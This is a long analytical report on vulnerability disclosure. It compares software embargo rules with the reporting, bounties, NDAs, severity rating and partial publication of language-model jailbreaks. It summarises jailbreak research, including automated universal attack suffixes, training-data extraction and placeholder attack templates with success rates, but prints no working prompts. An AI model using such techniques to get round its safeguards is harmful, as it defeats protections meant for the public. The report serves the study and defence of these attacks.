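The researcher can publish the technical details on day 80, 30 days after the fix. If the vendor had released no fix by day 90, the researcher would have published the details then. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix by day 104 can get an extension, but the details still come out by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days, instead of 90, to release a fix.

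Project Zero introduced the 30-day wait in 2021 to give users time to update. Under its 2020 rules, it normally published on day 90, regardless of when the vendor released a fix (Willis, 2021). Users had 70 days to update if the vendor took 20 days to release the fix, but only one day if it took 89.

An advisory and an exploit can be published on different dates. Users need the advisory to protect themselves, but they can install an update without knowing how to attack the old version. When CERT/CC began publishing flaws after 45 days, it continued to withhold exploits, Government Technology reported at the time.

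Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw but is usually far from a complete attack. The team argues that defenders can use the code to test fixes, detect attacks and decide which updates are urgent. It also argues that attackers would nearly always have to do substantial further work to use the code, because a real attack typically combines several flaws. This second argument doesn't apply to code that attackers can use without changes.

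The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are more cautious with exploits. According to *Security bugs* in the kernel's documentation, they ask for code that reproduces the flaw but won't publish a reporter's exploit without consent, even after the embargo.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so Project Zero considers a public source-code fix usually equivalent to disclosure. Developers fixed one Linux flaw publicly but told only a closed list of engineers why the change mattered. An outsider noticed the change, worked out its significance and announced the flaw, which ended the embargo.

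Some vendors therefore keep the fix private too. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) maintains BIND, a program that helps computers find the numerical address behind a website's name. ISC warns some important users three to five business days before publication and operating system maintainers up to 24 hours before. It then releases the advisory and the corrected software together.

### Current deadlines

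Deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different points. CERT/CC and Project Zero count from about the time of the report, while the Linux kernel team counts from the start of the release process, when a fix is ready. Openwall hosts linux-distros, a private mailing list where companies and projects that package Linux share unpublished flaws. The list's deadline starts with the first message there about the flaw.

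| Body | Limit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier if attackers are using the flaw; later if the fix requires, for example, a new technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after an earlier fix | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; up to 14 days' grace |
| Linux kernel | 7 days once a fix is ready | 14 days for exceptional cases |
| linux-distros | 14 days | Openwall asks people not to request more |

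Embargoes can be shorter in practice. In January 2025, flaws in the programs Git and rsync each spent about five days on the linux-distros list before publication, according to Openwall's records.

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The team counted 1,927 reports between February 2015, when it began allowing extensions, and July 2025. Vendors issued a fix for 1,629 of these (85%) within 90 days and for another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a fix.

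Those figures don't show how quickly the vendors would have acted without a deadline. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. It credits its policy, but the vendors might have improved for other reasons.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver long before the phone makers that use it send customers an update. With an early announcement, those phone makers know to expect a fix. The team publishes no technical details at that stage, and Willis argues that attackers learn little from hearing that a complicated product has a flaw.

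The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 107 reports from that year. Vendors had fixed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. Another 44 were still within the deadline and six were overdue, five of them about Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. A comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google benefits when the team reduces confidence in competitors' products, but the public list at least exposes Google's own delays too.

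Willis hoped the trial would also help people track how long fixes take to reach users. So far it has helped little with this, because Project Zero lists the date the first known user device received protection as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws.

### Evidence on faster fixes and more attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether disclosing flaws makes vendors act faster. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and compared vendors' behaviour before and after flaws became public. Disclosure made vendors nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

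For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a fix on any given day, disclosure would raise that to about 2.5%, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. The study is good evidence that publicity puts pressure on vendors, but the flaws disclosed early weren't a random sample, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of flaws that became public.

Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. They then checked whether each file had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

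Both sides of the dispute can cite this study. The early attacks show that attackers can know about a flaw while it is still secret from users, but the later surge suggests that secrecy had protected most potential victims. The study can't show which publication caused the surge, because an advisory, a fix and an exploit may appear close together. The figure of 100,000 is also a maximum, and the method misses attacks that leave no malicious file on the computer.

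More recent figures suggest users have less time to update. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by the security company Mandiant, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018–2019, 32 days for 2021–2022 and five days for 2023. Of the 138 flaws it studied for 2023, attackers had used 97 before a fix existed. These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so they don't mean attackers exploit a typical flaw within five days. But they suggest Project Zero's 30-day wait offers little protection against the fastest attackers, who can study the fix instead of waiting for the published details.

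### Embargoes when AI tools find the same flaws

An embargo only protects users while attackers don't know about the flaw. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding it independently. They would find it during a 30-day embargo about 8% of the time and during a 90-day embargo about 23% of the time. If AI tools raised the weekly chance to 20%, those figures would be about 62% and 94%. Faster rediscovery therefore makes a long embargo harder to defend.

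This problem became urgent in spring 2026, as people used language models to search open-source software for flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list on 28 April, Stanley (2026) asked whether embargoes on such flaws still had any point. He coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, which were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports. He also worried that maintainers were pasting secret details into public AI services to get help with fixes, because those services might train on the details and later reveal them to others.

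Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the bigger risk was that someone else would independently find the same flaw, since a tool that finds it for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. He advised treating any flaw found by a language model as already public.

The next day Stanley gave three reasons for handling reports in public. The high number of private reports was causing accidental leaks, developers were using public AI services despite the embargoes, and more volunteers could help with a public report. He also passed on three objections from colleagues. Some business contracts bar AI companies from training on customers' data. New data takes about six months to enter a model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day limit. And AI searches are slow and expensive, so the claim that anyone could repeat one means only that anyone with enough time and money could find any flaw.

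The first two objections only answer the worry about leaks through AI services. The third addresses rediscovery, but maintainers' experience counts against it. Bagnall (2026) wrote that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. He quoted another participant, Clemens Lang, who had seen independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo. Bagnall didn't say how common duplicates used to be, and these duplicates came from people who report flaws, not from attackers. But attackers can use similar tools and have no reason to tell anyone what they find.

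Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed while developers wait. He already releases fixes at once and leaves unnecessary details out of their public descriptions. But Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a fix into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone can update at the same time. AI tools therefore make it riskier both to delay a fix and to release it before distributors are ready.

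The Linux kernel developers went furthest. In May they accepted Tarreau's proposed new rules for security reports. Under the current version, anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because researchers often find the same bug on the same day. But the reporter must not publish the code that reproduces it, which attackers could use, and should send that code to maintainers only if they ask.

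Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, defended the change in an announcement quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026). He wrote that duplicates had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". A participant in *Documentation*, the kernel mailing-list thread on the rules, objected that few people may have found a bug even if anyone could, and that publication draws attention to it. This is Bostrom's attention hazard. The duplicate reports don't rule it out, because they show only that several people found the same bug, not that attackers in general knew about it.

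Other projects have changed less. In *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), ISC, which develops BIND, wrote that it would keep developing fixes in private until just before release. Coopersmith (2026), however, told the oss-security list that the makers of three programs like BIND seemed to agree that embargoes had lost their point. He linked to *Brace for Upgrades*, a talk by Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) from the same month as ISC's article. In their slides, the speakers do warn of rediscovery and broken embargoes. On workload, they report that BIND had 11 confirmed flaws by 20 May 2026, compared with eight in all of 2025, and that fewer than 10% of the reports it received were valid.

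GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after 1 August 2026, whether or not the reporter used AI (GNOME, 2026). Its maintainers usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, so most of the 90 days only delayed publication. Once a flaw was public, other contributors sometimes tried to fix it. GNOME considered immediate disclosure too extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to fix everything urgently.

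Even the shorter deadline needs somebody to enforce it. The coordinator who announced the change had tracked GNOME's security reports since 2020, with support from the software company Red Hat, and planned to stop tracking new ones on 1 November 2026. At the time of the announcement, nobody had agreed to take over.

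## Applying security disclosure rules to jailbreaks

Coordinated disclosure works well for a flaw like the one in the phone's photo app. One vendor makes the app and can write a fix. The researcher can check the fix by reopening the same picture, and users can install the fix. The most harmful thing in the report is a picture that makes an old version of the app misbehave. The table shows how far these assumptions hold for jailbreaks.

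| Assumption | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor is responsible | Usually true, though many products can share a faulty component | The same prompt may work on several companies' models |
| The vendor can fix the flaw | Developers correct the faulty code | Developers can block known prompts, but similar ones may still work |
| Others can check the fix | The triggering code stops working | Answers vary, so one refusal proves little |
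| Users can update | Most can install a new version | Hosted models change for everyone at once, downloaded copies not at all |
| The report is safe to hold | It contains code that becomes less useful as people update | It may contain a weapons procedure or illegal images |

### Two disclosures from 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a program that generates jailbreaks automatically. They developed the attack on open-weight models, but the resulting prompts also worked on commercial ones. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, compared with 2.1% on Claude.

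Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but their disclosure statement doesn't specify a waiting period. They left the full prompts out of the paper to reduce harm, but released code that anyone could use to generate attack strings. They also posted some exact strings on the project's website, expecting those strings to stop working.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" argued that its method was easy to implement, resembled earlier work, and would have occurred to any dedicated team. It also argued that publication would do little extra harm for the time being, because handmade jailbreaks were circulating widely. The paper predicted that the risk would grow as models began to act on their own, and expressed doubt that developers could ever fully solve the underlying problem.

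Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed software disclosure practice more closely with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They had found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, and recovered over 10,000 examples for about $200. The harm comes from leaked data rather than dangerous help, so this isn't a typical jailbreak. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing, the same period that Project Zero gives software vendors. They also informed the makers of the other models they had studied.

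As far as the researchers knew, the attack worked on only one production model, so a single company could deal with it. But in early August, before OpenAI received the report, several other people noticed the same odd behaviour and at least one posted about it. They didn't realise that the model was repeating its training data, so the embargo did more to keep the explanation secret than the attack itself.

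### Flaws that several developers share

Zou and colleagues had to tell four companies because their attack carried over from one model to another. Software researchers sometimes face the same problem when many products contain the same faulty component, and CERT/CC has long coordinated such cases. AI researchers mostly have to notify each company themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

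A shared flaw also makes it harder to choose a publication date. If one company fixes its model in a week and another needs three months, publishing after the first fix exposes the second company's users. If publication waits for every fix, the slowest company determines the date. If four AI developers worked independently and each had an 85% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, the rate for vendors in Project Zero's records, all four would meet the deadline only about half the time.

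Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing in stages. After the deadline, they could reveal that a jailbreak affected several models and name those that now block it, while withholding the prompt until the others block it too. This would still pressure the slower companies, though attackers would also learn which models to try.

### Fixes that cover part of the problem

A software developer can often point to the lines of code that caused a flaw, but the developer of a language model may be able to block a reported prompt without knowing why it worked. For example, OpenAI could block the prompt that Nasr and colleagues used to extract training data, but the model would still have memorised the text, and a different prompt might extract it.

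*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that every model is vulnerable in principle because no model learns a perfect boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Developers can still make attacks much harder. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak against one set of defences. In April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results show how much the effort needed can vary, but not that defences got worse, because they involved different companies' systems.

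A broader fix for a jailbreak can also block ordinary users' harmless requests, a tradeoff that rarely arises when fixing a software flaw. Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, which means its filters block many harmless requests close to dangerous cybersecurity ones as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A company could stop more jailbreaks by enlarging the margin further, but programmers would get more refusals on legitimate work.

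An embargo that lasts until a jailbreak is "fixed" needs to define that word. If it means that the company has blocked the exact prompt, the embargo could end within days while close variants still work, but if it means that the company has removed the weakness, the embargo might never end. A more workable rule would time the release of the prompt and the method separately. Researchers could publish the prompt once the company has blocked it and its obvious variants, and describe the method after a set period, whether or not the weakness remains.

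### Checking the fix

Running the triggering code once is usually enough to check a software fix, but checking a jailbreak fix takes many tries. Suppose a prompt worked half of the time before the fix and 5% of the time after it. A researcher who tries it ten times would see ten refusals about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and might wrongly conclude that the prompt no longer works. To be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 refusals in a row, and the result would apply only to that exact wording.

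The result also depends on where she tests it. In 2023 Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat window seemed to have a filter that the version for programmers lacked. A jailbreak could therefore seem fixed in one product and still work in another. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

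### Copies that nobody can update

Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing details of a vulnerability. Researchers who find a jailbreak in a hosted model don't need to wait, because the company can update the model for everyone at once. The company can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

The same model may run on more than one company's computers. After Nasr and colleagues published their paper, a reporter for The Decoder tested GPT-3.5 on both OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's copy no longer produced unrelated text, but Microsoft's still did. The reporter couldn't confirm that the text came from the training data, so this is only weak evidence of a continuing leak. Still, it suggests that researchers should ask which copies a fix covers.

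With an open-weight model, a 90-day embargo gives the developer time to improve the next release and warn people about the current one, but downloaded copies will be just as vulnerable when the embargo ends. For these models, the length of the embargo should depend on how long it takes to warn the people who run them, especially those who have built products on them. A longer embargo delays research without protecting many more people.

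### Reports that are dangerous to hold

A full report of a successful jailbreak includes the model's harmful answer. If that answer is a correct weapons procedure, everyone who handles the report has a copy of it. When the same jailbreak works on a dozen developers' models, it seems necessary to send the report to all of them, which creates a dozen more copies.

When a model produces sexual images of children, real or synthetic, a researcher who saves one as evidence may be breaking the law, and so may the company that receives it. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offer any guidance on this.

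Finding a jailbreak can also put a researcher at legal risk, since asking a model for forbidden material usually violates the developer's terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. In 2024 OpenAI extended one to research on its models' behaviour, although it took reports of problems with that behaviour through a separate form, outside its main security programme.

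A collection of reports may be more dangerous than any single report, because someone who breaks into it would get every unfixed attack at once. As one precaution, the researcher can leave the harmful answer out of the first report and send the prompt with a description of the output. The company can then run the prompt on its own systems if it needs to see more.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

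OpenAI pays for one narrow kind of jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its Bio Bounty Program would become permanent and that the reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge would rise from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers can apply at any time, but those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to the April application page, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), the NDA then covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications, so a participant who felt that the company had ignored a serious finding couldn't say so publicly.

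OpenAI also has a Safety Bug Bounty, but jailbreaks are outside its scope, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition favours flaws that resemble software bugs and could exclude a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix.

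Anthropic's disclosure rules depend on the type of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that its bounty for jailbreaks about CBRN weapons requires an NDA, under which participants can't disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. In mid-2026 it opened a second, unpaid programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can take part without an NDA. Participants can tell other affected developers about a jailbreak, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

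Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after a dispute with the US government over Fable 5. That fits the timing, but the two kinds of finding also differ in ways that could justify some of the extra secrecy. If a model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's developers can fix it, whereas no software update can protect people from a chemical weapon. This is a reason to keep the model's answer secret, but it doesn't justify permanently hiding the jailbreak's existence.

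Other developers offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks and harmful content from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. Longpre and colleagues note, however, that Google's programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, he received only an automatic reply.

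Google's stated reason is that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' filter did in tests. Both points can be true, because a filter may stop most attacks of a known kind within days, while making the model itself resistant takes years.

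Even if Google is right about the fix, that isn't a reason to refuse reports. A company can't investigate a problem it hasn't heard of, and it may be able to limit access while it looks for a solution. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they found two options, neither of which lets a researcher describe an attack method. One is a button for marking an answer as unsafe, which sends no acknowledgement. The other is a form for legal complaints, which comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

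### The argument over confidentiality terms

The best reason for an NDA is that it prevents publication before a fix, when a working jailbreak is most useful to attackers. It also lets a company share sensitive material, such as the questions in a biosafety challenge, with people it doesn't employ. Because fixes are often partial, secrecy may remain useful after the company has blocked the original prompt. A fixed disclosure deadline could do more harm for jailbreaks than for software, since attackers can often use a universal jailbreak as published, while Project Zero's code usually needs more work before they can use it.

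The usual objection is that current NDAs go much further than these reasons require. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for a limited embargo but object to terms that never expire. The public doesn't learn how often jailbreaks succeed or how quickly companies respond. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, which could leave that company's users exposed.

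NDAs may deter the jailbreakers they are meant to cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology programme but thought that signing an NDA "in this area is a lot to ask". Some jailbreakers instead publish on social media without warning the company. A few comments can't show how common this is, and nobody knows how many of those people would have reported privately on better terms.

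According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Its open cyber programme is legitimate but unpaid, and the bounties that do pay require confidentiality. No developer described here offers both pay and the right to publish.

Companies may also avoid reports for fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a developer that documents a risk creates evidence someone could later use to sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may partly explain why people who report jailbreaks get no reply. The motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a particular report for this reason, and silence from an understaffed safety team would look the same to outsiders.

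### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Disputes about publication are often about how dangerous a jailbreak is, and in the Fable 5 dispute nobody could settle that question. CNAS recounts that within days of the model's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem or disable access, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from everyone. The company described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by verbal evidence, while the government described a report from a highly credible partner. Outsiders had no success rate or example to help them judge between the two accounts.

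Anthropic restored access around the start of July and published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

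Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily attackers could obtain the technique.

Raters add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it afterwards, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain rates 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate 0.

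The scale also makes severity depend partly on disclosure. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also makes a researcher's finding look less serious if she keeps it confidential. If a company used the scale to decide which flaws to fix first or how much to pay, publishing could bring her a faster response or a larger payment.

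The draft also leaves unclear how to score a technique that is easy to find but still confidential. A technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" should get the full score, yet confidentiality alone seems enough for a zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Others could repeat that work, so a trusted reporter's silence would give little protection. Assessors would do better to estimate how soon somebody else will find the technique.

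CNAS proposes a similar rating that includes how widely a jailbreak has spread. It distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a working prompt, which more people can use. That distinction is closer to the choice authors face about what to print.

### Proposals for a shared system

In 2025, 34 researchers and practitioners proposed a general system for reporting AI flaws, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. In a standard report, researchers would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and say which policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they should also state how often the output appears, which would help a company check a fix. Developers would offer safe harbour and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected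 and decide how long to delay publication.

FLARE-AI is a partial attempt to build this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The nine include general reporting forms from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies' private jailbreak bounties have stricter terms. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

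The team then built a single form with six required fields, which produces a report that a researcher can download or send to several organisations at once. By default the form stores nothing, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed attacks. If a report involves sexual images of children, the form blocks the material and directs the reporter to the authorities. It launched in July 2026 as a demonstration, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. The form makes reporting easier, but it can't make a company respond and doesn't set an embargo.

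Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation with more authority. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak with help from specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are, and how long fixes take.

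| Proposal | Who receives the report | Who judges its severity | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and Appel | A coordination centre, then everyone affected | The centre and the recipients | The flaw, after a delay |
| FLARE-AI | Organisations the reporter chooses | Each recipient | Whatever the reporter or recipients publish |
| CNAS | Two US government agencies | The agencies | What the agencies authorise |
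| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | An independent organisation, then developers and governments | The organisation | A general account after the embargo, plus statistics |

Each arrangement has a weakness. Government agencies could test a jailbreak on many companies' models, but researchers abroad may not want a US agency to decide what they publish. An independent organisation could resist a company that wanted to play down a finding, but it would have to hold dangerous material and would depend on the same companies for money. Gleave also leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows first-hand how developers respond and has a stake in how outside testing develops.

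Some changes wouldn't require a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, exchange data on jailbreaks, and accept reports all year. OpenAI had made its biology programme permanent a few weeks before they wrote. Under their proposal, NDAs would cover only complete prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and could publish a general account once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed.

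This compromise withholds the text that attackers could copy but lets the public learn that a jailbreak existed and how the company dealt with it. It would put less pressure on a slow company than Project Zero's deadline does, because the company would face embarrassment but not the release of a working attack. Readers would also have to trust the researcher's account or an outside expert's, because they couldn't rescore the answers themselves.

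The proposal is less clear about what a "general account" may contain. In the aeroplane test, the tester could announce that she had jailbroken model A, that an expert had confirmed the folding steps, and that the company took 40 days to respond, but she would withhold her message and the eight steps. The proposal doesn't specify whether she could describe her technique. Others could rebuild the attack from a detailed description, as Fang and colleagues' program did from published papers.

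## Ways to publish part of the evidence

There are at least eight ways to release part of the evidence, including the general account that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Papers often combine several of them.

| Form | What people receive | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | The method in words, without the strongest prompts | Why the attack works | Readers can't test a vague account, and attackers can rebuild a precise one |
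| Sanitized example or template | A harmless stand-in, or a prompt with a gap in it | What an attack looks like | Somebody can fill the gap |
| Item-level labels | One score per test, without text | Whether the totals add up, and where failures cluster | Nobody can check a label |
| Files for reviewers | Everything for reviewers, a redacted version for the public | That a reviewer could check the claims | Readers don't know whether anyone did |
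| Controlled access | Withheld material for approved applicants | Whether others can repeat the result | The authors often choose who may check them |
| Partial removal | The data without its most dangerous part | Most of what a full release would show | The remaining data may not be typical |
| Cryptographic commitment | A code now, the text later | When the text existed, and that nobody has changed it | The text may still be false |
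| Outside confirmation | The verdict of someone who saw the material | That somebody else agrees | Readers have to trust the checker |

### General descriptions

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their paper, *Jailbroken* (2023), describes their strongest attacks in general terms and leaves out the exact prompts. They hoped to make misuse harder "while the issues we highlight are resolved", but they set no date for releasing the prompts.

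The main result of Wei and colleagues' paper is that its new attacks succeeded on more than 96% of harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' red-teaming. Readers can't rerun the strongest attacks. They also have good reason to want to see the models' answers, because Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it addressed the request, without scoring its quality or accuracy. They say the answers often seemed informative and accurate, but this is only an anecdotal observation.

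Wei and colleagues' explanation of why safety training fails has been useful even without the missing prompts. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to interpret a new attack by Icaro Lab, the group behind the poetry study. But a good explanation also helps people design attacks, and Wei and colleagues used theirs to find the attacks in their own paper.

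Bisconti and colleagues describe their prompts only in outline. They write that this is enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the setup, while limiting how far the technique spreads. A public paper seems unlikely to do both, because a description precise enough for a professional is also precise enough for an attacker with the same skills.

### Templates with the request removed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, present a program that writes attack prompts. They released its templates with a placeholder where the harmful request would go, and they call the collection "desensitized".

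Anybody can put a request back in, as with the patterns printed in *REPRO*. The user doesn't have to do this by hand, because the same repository contains a list of harmful requests and a quick-start program that runs the attack once the user has entered a key for a model. On eight of the nine models in the main comparison, the attack needed fewer than 1.2 tries per success, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it needed 2.8. These are old models, and newer ones may resist better.

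Developers can also combine the templates with many requests, which makes the release useful for testing filters. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. Disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper, so they released working templates without being able to report a fix.

The poetry team's baking poem has the opposite fault, because no model would refuse to give a cake recipe.

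Wei and colleagues found a better compromise for their weaker attacks, printing several in full with a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused the plain request, so readers can see whether an attack changes the response, and an answer would do little damage. But a reader could use the same attacks with a more harmful request, so this kind of example suits attacks that are weak, widely known or already blocked.

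### Labels without text

A list of scores without prompts or answers gives an attacker little help, but it still lets readers check many of a paper's claims. For example, Owiredu-Ashley published scores for every round of his 15 conversations. He writes that Gemini lost three of ten possible attack turns because his attacker model refused to write a prompt. But ten is the limit for a single conversation, and Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total. The refusals therefore affected about 7% of the rounds, not 30%, and they explain less of Gemini's apparent resistance than he suggests.

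Other figures in the study are consistent with each other. The 15 conversations lasted 115 rounds in total, and 112 of those produced an answer to score. Three judges scoring 112 answers would give 336 verdicts, the number he reports.

Labels also show whether models fail on the same requests, which totals don't show. In the aeroplane test, model A failed on 12 requests and model B on three. If B's three are all among A's 12, those three are probably hard for any model. If none are, the two models seem to have different weaknesses.

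However, a reader can't tell whether any particular label is right, because a 1 from a careless judge looks the same as a 1 from an expert or one that the author made up.

If the requests come from a public list, readers can look up each one by its item number. This usually helps, because they can see what the tester asked for without getting the attack prompt. But a table that matches item numbers to named models also shows which product answers which dangerous question. For the most dangerous requests, authors could give the category of harm instead of the number.

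### Full files for reviewers

Authors can also give reviewers all the evidence and publish a redacted version. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, planned to do this for a new jailbreak. They gave reviewers a repository that included the harmful answers, so the reviewers could check the success rates by hand. If the paper was accepted, they would remove the explicit harmful content and keep the attack templates and code public.

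The paper reports success rates, as judged by a language model and by people, for the full attack, five reduced versions of it and three added defences, each tested on seven models. The two sets of rates are identical in all 63 cases. Perhaps the automated judge was unusually good, or perhaps the people mostly confirmed its verdicts. Disagreements could also have cancelled out, but that is very unlikely to happen every time. To find out which explanation is right, readers would need the models' answers and both sets of labels, not just the tables.

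The plan's timing is flawed because Liu and colleagues put the paper online before acceptance, with the repository's address in it. Anonymizing the repository hides the authors' names but doesn't stop the public from opening the files. Unless they restricted access in some other way, anybody who read the preprint could have downloaded the full version before the redacted one existed. The paper is also inconsistent, describing the unredacted files as material for peer review in one passage and all the artifacts as publicly available in another.

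Wang and colleagues took more care with the answers they collected, putting them in an encrypted archive and planning to give reviewers the password in an appendix. This protects the answers only if every public copy of the paper omits the password, as the preprint seems to.

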